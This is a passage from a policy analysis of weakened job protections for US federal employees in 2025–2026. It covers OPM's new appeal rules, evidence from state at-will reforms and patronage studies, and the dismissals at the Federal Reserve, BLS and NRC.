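The Federal Circuit's June 17 order in *Jackler v. DOJ* (2026) sent the case straight to the full court, which had not ruled by early December. Ricketts notes that the court's rules say it will "almost never" allow this. The last case it had heard as a full court concerned Trump's worldwide tariffs, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026).

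Argument is set for December 10. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the court will consider whether the 1978 Act's protections conflict with the president's removal power. That question covers far more people than immigration judges. A ruling for Jackler and Jaroch would end the Board's use of the test, unless the Supreme Court disagreed.

### Appeals that now go to OPM

The Board hears any appeal that a law, rule or regulation assigns to it (MSPB 2026, February notice). Several kinds of appeal were based on OPM's regulations instead of a statute, so OPM could take them away without a vote in Congress. It did so in three rules published on August 3, 2026. A fourth rule changed how agencies carry out layoffs (Wagner 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

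| Reason for losing the job | Who heard the appeal before | Who hears it under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct or poor performance, under the ordinary procedure | The Board | The Board, unless it finds that the official is an officer it cannot protect |
| Layoff | The Board | OPM |
| Dismissal during a probationary or trial period, on limited grounds | The Board | OPM |
| Unsuitability, meaning character or conduct that makes someone unfit for federal work | The Board | OPM |

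OPM's implementation guide (2026) says the changes apply only to new cases. OPM's main argument is speed. According to FedManager's *OPM Proposes Taking Over Key Federal Employee Appeals*, OPM noted that the Board took an average of 109 days to issue a first decision in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026) also says the change would make layoffs cheaper for agencies.

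A quicker decision would help people who have lost their pay. But OPM planned to decide suitability appeals mainly from written documents. A hearing would be possible only when the facts were in dispute, and employees could not appeal further to the Board. An employee who suspects a hidden motive for her dismissal may have little evidence to submit in writing until she can question the people who dismissed her.

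Suitability cases are the most worrying, because OPM can both order the dismissal and hear the appeal. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*, reports that another new rule lets OPM remove employees across the government over their suitability and conduct. Employees who challenge their removal must appeal to OPM, whose director the president can dismiss at will. Congress ended this combination of manager and judge in 1978, and OPM has restored it for these cases. A coalition of unions sued on August 24, calling the suitability rules and new rules on staff appraisals an end-run around the 1978 Act, according to Wagner (2026) in *Unions*.

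The Board has also loosened its review of the cases it still hears. Since a 1981 ruling, it had expected agencies to weigh 12 factors before choosing a penalty, including whether they had treated similar offences alike. It no longer requires this analysis in every case, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Job Shifts Lose Appeal Options Under New Rules*. Comparing how an agency treated similar offences can expose a pretext, as it did in the airport screener's case.

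The State Department has its own appeals board, and the administration has also limited that board's power over dismissals. The administration says the secretary of state has the final word, Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*.

### Why employees cannot simply go to court

Courts read the 1978 Act as sending most disputes over federal jobs to the Board and then to an appeals court, so an employee who distrusts the Board cannot normally start in a district court. The exception that helped Comans and Comey is narrow, and agencies may be able to avoid it.

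Immigration judges came close to opening a wider exception in a separate case about their right to speak in public. In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, sent the case back to a district judge to determine whether the system still worked as Congress had intended after Trump's removals at the Board and the Office of Special Counsel. If the judge had found that it did not, employees might have been able to skip the Board.

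The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on May 26, 2026, because neither side had raised the argument. Baker and colleagues explain that another employee can therefore still raise it. But Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote that the argument was also wrong. In their view, the removals changed the conditions under which the law operates but not the law itself, and judges may not rewrite a statute just because it no longer achieves its purpose. Their reading of a judge's role is respectable, but it leaves employees with a system designed around an independent board that no longer exists.

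### Whether staff protection depends on an independent enforcer

These events suggest that job protection depends on the independence of whoever enforces it. They do not prove that Kerner and Woodruff ruled for the government because they feared dismissal. They based their test on a phrase from the Supreme Court, and Biden had nominated Kerner. Protecting Harris might not have changed the result either. Trump could lawfully have filled the seat that fell vacant in early 2025, and his nominee and Kerner could then have outvoted her. Fixed terms slow a president's influence over a board but do not stop him from choosing members who agree with him.

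The main counterargument is that judges with life tenure still review the Board, can correct its legal mistakes, and have issued rulings that limit what it can do. In *Denise Davis v. Department of Defense*, decided on June 9, 2026, Board members Kerner and Woodruff ruled for a cybersecurity specialist whom the Defense Department had dismissed without letting her respond. The department had argued that she had no right of appeal because she was still in a three-year probationary period. They rejected this argument, citing a Federal Circuit precedent that they called binding. So the Board does not simply approve whatever agencies do, although the dismissal dated from Biden's presidency and the case did not test Trump's constitutional claims.

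Court review protects employees less when the facts are in dispute. The Federal Circuit generally accepts the Board's findings if substantial evidence supports them, so it may not overturn a decision that depended on whether the Board believed the employee's manager. The court also reviews decisions by the Board, and it is unclear whether it could review an appeal decided by OPM.

Delay also matters, because an agency that wants to be rid of an inconvenient expert may not mind losing in court two years later. Jackler and Jaroch will have waited 22 months by the time the Federal Circuit hears them. They received pay after the administrative judge ruled for them in August 2025, but the department kept them away from work, and its duty to pay them ended when the Board reversed that ruling.

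## What happened where public staff gained or lost job protection

Some American states have moved their own staff to at-will employment, in a few cases decades before Trump's orders, and their experience provides some evidence on whether a government works better when it can dismiss staff without cause. There are also studies of the opposite change, in which public staff gained protection, and of places where many staff lose their posts when a new party wins.

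### At-will employment in Georgia and Florida

At least 34 states employ some staff at will, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *At-Will Employment*, but only seven have at-will systems that cover most of their employees. Texas was the first of the seven, in 1985.

Georgia followed in 1996 under a Democratic governor, Zell Miller, who told legislators that the state's merit system "only provides cover for bad workers". A new law made everyone the state hired after July 1 of that year an at-will employee. It also introduced performance pay, let agencies set their own pay scales and procedures for hiring and firing, and required each agency to run its own appeals process.

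Florida's reform resembles Schedule Policy/Career more closely, because it removed protection from people who already had it and applied mainly to senior jobs. In 2001 Governor Jeb Bush signed the Service First law, which moved about 16,000 managers, supervisors and staff in confidential jobs into an at-will category. They received more paid leave and better benefits but could no longer appeal a dismissal. *Bureaucratic Departures After Civil Service Rollbacks* (Goehring, 2025) found that the category grew from about 3 percent of the full-time state workforce to more than 17 percent. By comparison, Trump's June 2026 order covered about 0.4 percent of the federal workforce.

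Advocates of at-will employment present Georgia and Florida as successes. In *What Georgia Could Teach Trump About How to Drain the Swamp*, Lucas (2017) recommended Georgia's law to the first Trump administration two months after it took office. The America First Policy Institute's *At-Will Employment in the Career Service Would Improve Florida State Government* (2022) cites Florida personnel directors who reported that the 2001 change had improved state operations. It urges the state to make its remaining protected staff at-will because their appeals can take six months.

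The Partnership for Public Service, which opposes Schedule Policy/Career, cites the same states as a warning. It found no evidence that at-will employment improves performance and some evidence that it leads to political dismissals. Both organisations rely heavily on the opinions of personnel managers.

### What managers and employees reported

The Partnership collected the main survey results. The multistate results come largely from two studies. *State government human resource professionals' commitment to employment at will* (Coggburn, Battaglio, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) surveyed personnel staff in Georgia, Florida, Texas and Mississippi. *At-Will Employment in the States* (Kim and Kellough, 2014) used a 2010 survey of personnel directors in six states, including Georgia and Florida.

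| Statement | Who answered | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employment made it easier to fire people | Georgia state employees | More than 75% |
| The reform made the workforce more productive and responsive | Georgia state employees | 23.5% |
| Employees are more productive when they are at will | Personnel directors in six states | Less than 20% |
| At-will employment helps to make employees conform to agency heads' priorities | Personnel staff, in two surveys | 53% to 60% |
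| Agencies sometimes fire competent people to make room for others with connections | Personnel staff in four states | More than 30% |
| People in my agency have lost their jobs for political reasons | Georgia personnel staff | More than 30% |
| At-will employment discourages employees from freely objecting to management's directives | Mississippi personnel directors | Nearly 40% |
| At-will employment discourages employees from reporting wrongdoing | Mississippi personnel directors | Nearly 30% |

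The answers on patronage are worrying but hard to interpret, because a personnel manager who had heard of one such dismissal in ten years could agree that it "sometimes" happens. Goehring, who reviewed this research, concluded that personnel officials are fairly positive about at-will employment, especially about how responsive it makes staff, and that relatively few employees linked it to politically motivated management. In Florida, a year after the change, employees who had lost protection were more likely to suspect a financial motive, and 61 percent thought the aim was to "downsize government".

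Personnel staff were more likely to see an effect on obedience than on productivity. Each side was therefore partly right about what would happen. A president who wants staff to follow his priorities might welcome more obedience, but the Mississippi answers suggest that some employees also stop raising objections their superiors ought to hear.

The evidence on morale in Georgia conflicts. A 2000 study by the state's personnel agency and two universities found no serious problem with job satisfaction, according to Governing magazine. In a 2006 survey of more than 250 personnel professionals, the public administration scholar Paul Battaglio found that most thought at-will employment had made the workplace less trusting and less motivating. According to GSDRC, a service that summarises research, he also concluded that at-will employment may have eroded the open discussion of policy that reformers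 hoped to encourage. Timing may explain some of the difference, because in 2000 many Georgia employees had probably joined before the reform and still had their old rights. The two studies also covered people in different jobs, and in the earlier one the state was helping to assess its own policy.

A more basic weakness of these surveys is that researchers generally did not ask the same questions before the reforms. States also changed pay, hiring and job classifications at the same time, so respondents may have credited or blamed at-will employment for the effects of those changes. The Partnership acknowledges that the research on performance consists entirely of such surveys, so its finding of "no evidence" of improvement mostly means that nobody has measured performance directly.

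In Mississippi between 1998 and 2007, at-will employees chose to leave at an average rate more than 26 percent higher than protected employees did. The two groups may have held different kinds of jobs, so job security may not explain the whole gap.

### Who left after Florida's reform

Goehring obtained monthly personnel records for 171,354 Florida employees from January 2000 to February 2004, so he did not have to rely on opinions. He compared people who lost job protection in July 2001 with colleagues who kept it.

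Before the reform, between 2 and 3 percent of each group left in a typical quarter. For more than a year afterwards, the at-will group was no more likely to leave than the protected group. A gap then opened, and in the second quarter of 2003 the estimated chance of leaving was nearly 6 percent for the at-will group and 3.5 percent for the protected group.

Goehring also tested whether the likely opponents of Governor Bush, a Republican, left first. At-will staff in agencies with more registered Democrats were no more likely to leave after the reform, even if they were among the best paid. Agencies whose budgets the legislature had cut did not lose more at-will staff either.

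The exception was the Department of Education. Bush had made education central to his campaign and later complained that the department's "status quo education bureaucrats" had fought his reforms. In January 2003 a change to the state constitution gave him control of the department, where about 42 percent of staff were by then at will. About 5 percent of those at-will employees left in the month before he took control, compared with about 1 percent of their protected colleagues and of at-will staff elsewhere. The Department of State came under Bush's control at the same time and had no similar rise in departures, but he had shown little interest in its work.

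The Partnership cites this result as proof that Bush and his appointees removed employees. Goehring is more careful because the records don't include reasons for the departures. He thinks dismissals are the more likely explanation, since voters had approved the change four years earlier and people who simply disliked it would probably have left over a longer period. Bush's team was also reorganising the department at the time, which may explain some of the departures better than politics does.

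Florida's experience should somewhat reassure supporters of Schedule Policy/Career, since most managers who lost protection kept their jobs, but it also gives reason for concern about the agencies a leader cares about most. The federal government may be a harder test because party control changes more often. According to the Partnership, one party has controlled both the legislature and the governor's office for most of the time since reform in most of the seven broadly at-will states, while the presidency has changed parties four times since 2001. Even *Life After Civil Service Reform*, the IBM Endowment for The Business of Government's 2002 study of Texas, Georgia and Florida, cautioned that the reforms might not transfer completely to the federal government.

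### Why officials learn more when they expect to stay

People who keep their jobs may still work differently once they can lose them easily, for example by learning less. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty set out this theory in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), and Goehring summarises it. Government jobs often require years of learning about rules, procedures and past decisions, and this knowledge has little value elsewhere. An official who may lose her job for political reasons has less reason to acquire it. Officials who care about policy also put more effort into learning when they have some influence over policy, because they expect to use what they learn.

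An invented example shows how much the expected stay matters. Suppose that learning how a regulatory programme works costs an official 10 units of effort and brings her 4 units of benefit in each year she stays in the post. She is certain to be there for the first year. After that, she has the same chance, *r*, of staying on each year. Her expected number of years in the post is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

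| Chance of staying each year | Expected years in post | Expected benefit | Benefit minus the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 80 | +70 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | −2 |

At 95 percent, learning is clearly worthwhile. At 50 percent, a sensible official would do the minimum and wait to see who wins the next election. (The example ignores the fact that people usually value distant benefits less than immediate ones.)

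Now suppose that her superiors rarely listen to her, so each year brings only 0.4 units of benefit instead of 4. Even with a 95 percent chance of staying, she would expect to get back only 8 units for an effort of 10, so job protection alone would not make it worthwhile for her to build expertise.

At-will employment need not destroy expertise. In this example, a fall in yearly retention from 95 to 90 percent halves the expected stay, but acquiring expertise is still worthwhile. If Florida's at-will staff had kept leaving at their peak rate of 6 percent a quarter, they would have stayed for just over four years on average, which is also long enough to make it worthwhile. The damage depends on how likely officials think they are to lose their jobs, and a few well-publicised dismissals could suddenly change that.

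The theory also helps explain complaints about a "deep state". The people who stay and become experts are often those who care most about policy, so the workforce becomes skilled but not neutral. An elected leader who wants their knowledge has to tolerate some of their influence.

In *Civil Service Reform, Self-Selection, and Bureaucratic Performance*, Gibbs (2020) presents a related model of officials whose motivation their managers cannot see directly. As Goehring explains, too much protection keeps unmotivated officials in their jobs, but with none at all, motivated officials must work so hard to stand out that some prefer to leave. If this is right, some protection is better than either extreme, but the model doesn't show whether the federal rules gave too much.

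### Post offices after patronage

The best evidence from a large American agency concerns the nineteenth-century Post Office, where clerks and carriers often lost their jobs after a presidential election. The Pendleton Act at first covered post offices with at least 50 employees, in 23 large cities. In 1893 a presidential order extended it to 556 more cities. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) uses the timing of this expansion to compare changes in cities that came under the Act with changes in cities that did not.

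The economists measured performance by counting errors in routing mail between cities. Clerks from a separate branch, the Railway Mail Service, recorded these errors, so post offices could not hide them. Across 2,319 cities, reform reduced errors by 15 to 20 percent. In a smaller group of cities with more detailed records, each carrier handled 8 to 10 percent more mail, and the cost per item fell by 10 to 12 percent.

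Xu said in the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) that lower turnover seemed to be the main cause of the improvement. The gains were greatest in presidential election years, when other offices were replacing many of their workers. Aneja and Xu found little sign that competitive examinations had changed who got the jobs. Five years after reform reached a city, about half of its post office's staff were still patronage appointees.

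The government chose the cities by the size of their post offices, not at random. The economists adjusted for size and many other differences, and they found the same pattern after 1883 and after 1893, which makes a coincidence unlikely. A study of the customs service by Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found no clear effect of the same law on the revenue offices collected. But it covered only 11 districts, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the Post Office.

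Opponents of Schedule Policy/Career can cite this study as evidence against patronage, but it is weaker evidence about the rights that reclassification removes. The postal workers gained merit hiring and a ban on political dismissals, but they had no outside appeal, and the government did not have to show cause for dismissing them until 1897, near the end of the period studied.

OPM promises much the same combination for Schedule Policy/Career, so the schedule's supporters could fairly argue that the Post Office improved under those terms. A politician has less reason to fire someone if he can't give the job to a supporter. But this is less reassuring for policy staff than for mail carriers, because an administration may want to remove an adviser because of her advice, whoever replaces her.

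### Brazilian schools after a change of mayor

Mayors in Brazil control many public jobs, including jobs in municipal schools. When the study below began, about 60 percent of the headmasters in these schools were political appointees. About two-thirds of teachers had passed an examination and held secure jobs, but the municipality could still move them to another school.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. A few votes could have changed the outcome, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. Comparing all places that changed their ruling party with all those that did not would be misleading, because voters may vote out a party whose schools are already getting worse.

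A year after a change of party, the rate at which schools replaced staff was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Akhtari and colleagues describe this drop as about a third of the effect of some of the most successful school reforms, such as smaller classes. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

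The economists also checked schools in the same municipalities that the mayor did not control. A change of party had no effect on staff or test scores there, so a local recession or a rise in crime could not explain the decline. Spending on education had not fallen, and it made no difference whether the winning party was on the left or the right. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but that explained only part of the drop in scores. Teachers also reported less training and less collaboration, which suggests that the disruption itself contributed to the decline.

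This is strong evidence that replacing many staff after an election can damage a public service. It is weaker evidence about the law on dismissal, because the researchers compared election results, not levels of job protection. Job protection also had limits in Brazil. A teacher who had it was hard to dismiss, but she could still be moved from the post where she knew the pupils and her colleagues. An American agency could likewise keep a protected expert on the payroll but assign her to other work.

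### Programmes under appointees and career managers

Research on federal managers comes closer to the level of job that Trump reclassified. George W. Bush's administration graded federal programmes with its Program Assessment Rating Tool. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) used these grades to compare programmes in bureaus run by political appointees with those in bureaus run by career officials. The study covered more than 600 programmes and 242 managers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in ThinkProgress' *In Praise of Bureacrats*.

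Programmes run by appointees received systematically lower grades than those run by career managers. Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005) reported from Lewis's early results that appointees were better educated and had more varied careers, but that career managers knew their agencies better and stayed longer. The administration had graded its own programmes, so hostility to its appointees is unlikely to explain the gap.

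Lewis and Nick Gallo later extended the analysis to 1,016 programmes and distinguished between kinds of appointee. Programmes run by appointees from the president's campaign or party got lower grades than those run by career managers or other appointees, according to The Monkey Cage's *presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). Gallo and Lewis accepted that such appointments give presidents political capital and arguably make government more accountable, so some presidents may be willing to accept lower grades.

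Presidents do not assign managers at random, though. They may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, or choose people who want a programme to shrink. Lewis discusses both problems, along with missing data, in the web appendix to *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2011). He also acknowledged that the grades are imperfect. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government nevertheless concludes, in a review of the wider research, that programmes run by appointees do worse on a range of measures.

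These studies compare political appointees with career managers, but staff in Schedule Policy/Career are still career staff. Losing the right of appeal does not itself make an experienced manager less capable. The findings matter if reclassification leads experienced managers to leave sooner or lets an administration give their work to its own appointees.

### The fall in federal employees' confidence

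Surveys of federal staff since Trump's return show a very large fall in confidence. Bednar compares results from 2024 with those of a later survey:

| Subject | 2024 | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Could report a violation of the law without reprisal or retaliation | 72% | 22.5% |
| Agency would not tolerate arbitrary action, favouritism or political coercion | 56% | 25.2% |
| Satisfied with their job | 64% | 32.7% |
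| Trust their workplace's political leaders | No figure given | 10.2% |
| Trust their colleagues | No figure given | 79.5% |

The figures on reporting violations are not strictly comparable because the question changed. In 2024 it was whether employees could report violations "without fear of reprisal". In the later survey it was whether they felt confident they could do so "without experiencing retaliation", which may be harder to predict. Someone might fear reprisal but still expect the law to protect her, or the reverse.

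The samples also differ. The later survey was aimed at all federal employees, but those who answered may not have been typical. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, and frightened ones less likely. Many employees had also left the government since 2024, so even perfectly representative samples would have described different workforces. These differences could explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain a fall of almost 50 points, particularly as scores on the other questions also fell sharply.

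The low trust in political leaders is harder to interpret without an earlier figure, because staff may never have trusted appointees as much as the colleagues they work with every day. Still, it suggests that few employees would expect sympathy if they brought bad news to a political superior.

Schedule Policy/Career cannot by itself explain these results. Bednar dates the drop in job satisfaction to 2025, and nobody lost protection under the schedule until June 2026. The first list also covered far too few employees to have caused them. If all 8,000 had stopped feeling safe to report a violation, the share of the whole workforce that felt safe would have fallen by about 0.4 percentage points. Even if 50,000 had, it would have fallen by only about 2.5 points.

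Bednar blames the administration's wider treatment of the civil service. By the end of 2025, agencies had dismissed thousands of probationary staff, and the MSPB had spent months without enough members to decide cases. Trump had announced reclassification on his first day back in office, so the prospect of it may have added to the anxiety. Bednar mentions preliminary research that found employees left when they expected to lose protection, before the president had acted. The surveys cannot show how much of the anxiety came from that expectation and how much from other causes.

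### What the evidence means for senior technical staff

The postal and school studies both found that a public service gets worse when it replaces many experienced people after an election. Lewis's results also suggest that experience matters, since the better-rated programmes had managers who knew their agencies and had stayed longer. None of this research found that at-will employment made staff more productive, though nobody has tested this well.

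Weak job protection led to high turnover in the Post Office before reform and in Brazil's municipal schools, but mostly not in Florida. A likely reason is that nineteenth-century politicians had supporters waiting for jobs, as many Brazilian mayors probably do, while Governor Bush had little to gain from replacing thousands of middle managers. A president who fills jobs on merit and cares about only a few agencies might behave more like Bush. In that case, government-wide departure counts would miss most of the effect.

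Stability also has drawbacks. The procurement officers that Spenkuch, Teso and Xu studied did slightly worse under a president of the other party, and because their jobs were protected, many stayed through such periods. Replacing them would have removed the political mismatch but lost their experience. Nobody has compared the harm from mismatch with the harm from lost experience for the same group of officials.

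None of these studies focuses on senior scientists, engineers or economists, and the results may not carry over to them easily. A postal supervisor can count misrouted letters, but it may take years to find out whether a safety assessment was right. This delay makes it easier for a manager to present an unwelcome finding as poor work. Experts also take longer to train than mail carriers, so each one who leaves is harder to replace.

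Senior experts often have other job offers. A toxicologist can use most of her training at a private company, so she would have reason to keep learning even in an insecure government job. Her knowledge of how one agency tests chemicals, and where its past assessments went wrong, is worth much less elsewhere. Insecurity is most likely to reduce this agency-specific knowledge. It may also make her refuse the government job.

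Candour is probably what matters most in such jobs, but the evidence on it is the weakest. It consists mainly of what personnel directors in a few states believed about other people's behaviour, and of federal surveys taken while many other things were changing. The June 2026 order allows a better test because it removed protection from some jobs and not from similar ones. Researchers could compare policy analysts at NOAA who lost protection with colleagues in similar posts who kept it, to see whether the two groups began to differ in resignations, written objections or forecast accuracy. They would need personnel records and job descriptions that the government has not published.

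## Protecting the head or the staff at the Federal Reserve, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Between June and August 2025, Trump dismissed or tried to dismiss a leader at each of three federal bodies that depend on specialists: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Federal Reserve. The law protected leaders and staff differently at each, which allows a rough comparison between protecting leaders and protecting staff.

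| | Federal Reserve | BLS | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the head | The president, only for cause | The president, at any time | The president, who needed a cause until *Slaughter* |
| Who can dismiss the staff | The Board of Governors, under its own rules | Managers, under the ordinary civil service law | Managers, under much the same law |
| Leader Trump acted against | Governor Lisa Cook, who stayed in office | Commissioner Erika McEntarfer, who left | Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who left |
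| Technical output since | No public sign of a change | Still unwelcome to the president, but less of it | Faster permits and a rewriting of the safety rules |

### Protected governors at the Federal Reserve

In *Cook*, the Supreme Court kept the Federal Reserve governors' protection against dismissal without cause, but Congress gave the Board's staff no similar guarantee. Under the U.S. Code, only the Federal Reserve Act and the Board's own rules govern staff employment, pay and leave. Congress gave the Board this control in 1933 as part of an effort to strengthen its independence, according to a GAO decision.

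The Board can therefore set its own terms for dismissing its economists, and the president cannot dismiss them. The wording also appears to keep Federal Reserve staff out of Schedule Policy/Career. The same provision lets the Board pay salaries from charges on the regional Federal Reserve banks. Those charges do not legally count as government money, so the White House cannot use the annual budget to shrink the staff.

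Cook's legal protection kept her in office when Trump tried to remove her. The governors also came under pressure when a U.S. attorney Trump had appointed opened a criminal investigation into the Federal Reserve's spending on a building renovation. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, got the government to drop the investigation by holding up every Federal Reserve confirmation until it did. The law professor Zachary Price recounts this in *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

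There appear to be no public reports of the Board dismissing economists for unwelcome forecasts, or of staff changing forecasts under pressure. That is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the Federal Reserve publishes its staff's internal forecasts only after about five years.

The staff's job security also depends on who the governors are. One governor's seat normally opens every two years, and resignations can open more. A president who filled most of the seats could end up with a Board willing to make its economists at-will employees, which it could do without a vote in Congress.

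### Career statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

BLS publishes the official figures on jobs and prices. The president can remove its commissioner without cause, because the law sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed", wording that the U.S. Code traces to the 1880s. Most of the staff are career economists and researchers in the Labor Department. They have the ordinary rights to notice, reply and appeal unless the president reclassifies their jobs.

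On August 1, 2025, BLS reported slow job growth in July and large downward revisions for May and June. Trump dismissed BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer the same day. He said the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. BLS routinely revises its first estimates as more employers reply, and Government Executive noted that revisions had been common under presidents of both parties.

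The commissioner would also have had difficulty rigging the numbers. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that she has no role in producing the job estimates and does not see them until shortly before their release. Even the conservative economist Diana Furchtgott-Roth defended the career staff in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*, noting that BLS had reported only 12,000 new jobs just before the 2024 election, when anyone manipulating the data to help Biden would have chosen a higher number.

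William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, took over temporarily. He told staff that their mission was "unchanged", according to The Washington Post's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*. In emails released under the Freedom of Information Act, staff called the dismissal "depressing" and "CRAZY!!", but also wrote about the importance of accurate numbers, according to the Associated Press' *'Crazy!!'*.

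BLS appears to have reported its figures honestly since then. It reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, and later a jump in inflation. On August 7, 2026, it again published large downward revisions for May and June, the biggest since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Hours later, the Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015 (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026). Under Matsumoto, BLS has continued to publish unflattering results, such as *Nonfarm employment little changed in September 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

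This is the best evidence from the three agencies that career staff can keep technical work honest after a president dismisses their head. But they have not had to do so under a hostile head. Both people who have led BLS since McEntarfer came from its own staff. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected.

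Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee at BLS, and that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. BLS would also announce such changes in advance and publish the research behind them. Those are good safeguards, but a later commissioner might not make the same promises.

The larger change at BLS has been in how much it can measure. Mutikani reports that the agency lost many experienced economists and statisticians to layoffs and resignations in 2025, and that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Most of the jobs it has advertised since are entry-level. It has cut the sample of prices behind the main inflation index and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. A government shutdown also prevented it from collecting the data for the October 2025 unemployment rate, which left the first gap in that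 series.

Some of this decline began before the current administration. According to Bloomberg Government, funding for BLS had fallen by about 20 percent since 2010 after adjusting for inflation, and Trump proposed to cut its funding and staff by a further 8 percent. Protection against dismissal without cause does not prevent layoffs, resignations or budget cuts. A statistician who keeps her job may still have too few colleagues or too small a sample to do it well. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that experts expect the lost expertise to take time to replace.

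Reclassification could still reach the statisticians. Erica Groshen, who led BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that the statisticians produce numbers that affect policy but "do not have a policy-influencing job". She feared that the administration would ignore this distinction and undermine trust. The June 2026 list in the Federal Register includes the chief of staff job at another statistical agency, the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service, but that is not yet an example of what Groshen feared, because a chief of staff is not a statistician's job.

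### Departures and faster licensing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC licenses nuclear reactors and inspects them for safety. Five commissioners lead it, and the 1974 law that created it gave them the same protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners had. *Slaughter* has almost certainly made that protection unenforceable, because licensing and enforcement are executive work.

Trump had already ignored it when he dismissed Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On June 13, 2025, Hanson received an email saying his position was "terminated effective immediately". The White House said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", as quoted in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson was the first commissioner any president had dismissed since the agency opened in 1975,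 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Nearly 30 former NRC officials and employees protested that the dismissal put politics above safety, Gardner reported for Reuters.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hires its staff in the excepted service under its own statute. An engineer there with enough service would ordinarily still have Chapter 75 protections against removal and could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But her protection may be easier to remove than that of a statistician at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because an agency head can reclassify excepted-service jobs like hers without action by the president. The Office of Personnel Management has told agencies not to do this for now.

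Many NRC staff left without being fired. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Some left before Trump returned to office, so he cannot be the only cause. GAO also heard that competition from industry had become a bigger problem.

The NRC's most senior career manager left in June 2025, the same month Hanson was dismissed. In January 2026, ten office director posts still had no permanent holder, including the head of the office that regulates reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

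In 2024 Congress tried to help the NRC compete for staff by giving it powers to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had used only one of these powers, paying $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, an average of less than $19,000 each. Officials attributed this partly to a reorganisation and a delayed tool for planning staff needs.

During this period the NRC was also carrying out a May 2025 executive order to speed up licensing. By September 2026 that work covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter in which two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked the NRC to justify the changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

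The radiation rules concerned them most. Reactor operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this principle with fixed thresholds. In some cases, employers could also average a worker's dose over several years, and operators could ask for higher limits on public exposure.

NRC licensing has become faster. On November 9, 2026, the agency issued a construction permit for a four-reactor plant in Texas, its third permit for an advanced reactor project that year. Staff had finished the safety review a month early. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that the agency credited a core team of experts and close work with the applicant.

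It is too early to know whether the reviews have become less careful. The old process may have been needlessly slow, and the Texas plant still needs a separate licence to operate. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires quicker decisions. But the change of direction came from the president's order and the commission's votes, and neither job protection for engineers nor the commissioners' protection on paper could have prevented it.

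### Price's argument that staff protection matters more

Price thinks the loss of protection for agency heads may matter less in practice than the fight over *Slaughter* suggests. Congress designed bodies such as the FTC to bring members of both parties towards a shared expert view, but he says partisanship defeated that plan long ago. Policy at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board has swung sharply from one president to the next, and presidents now appoint more people from congressional staff to such commissions.

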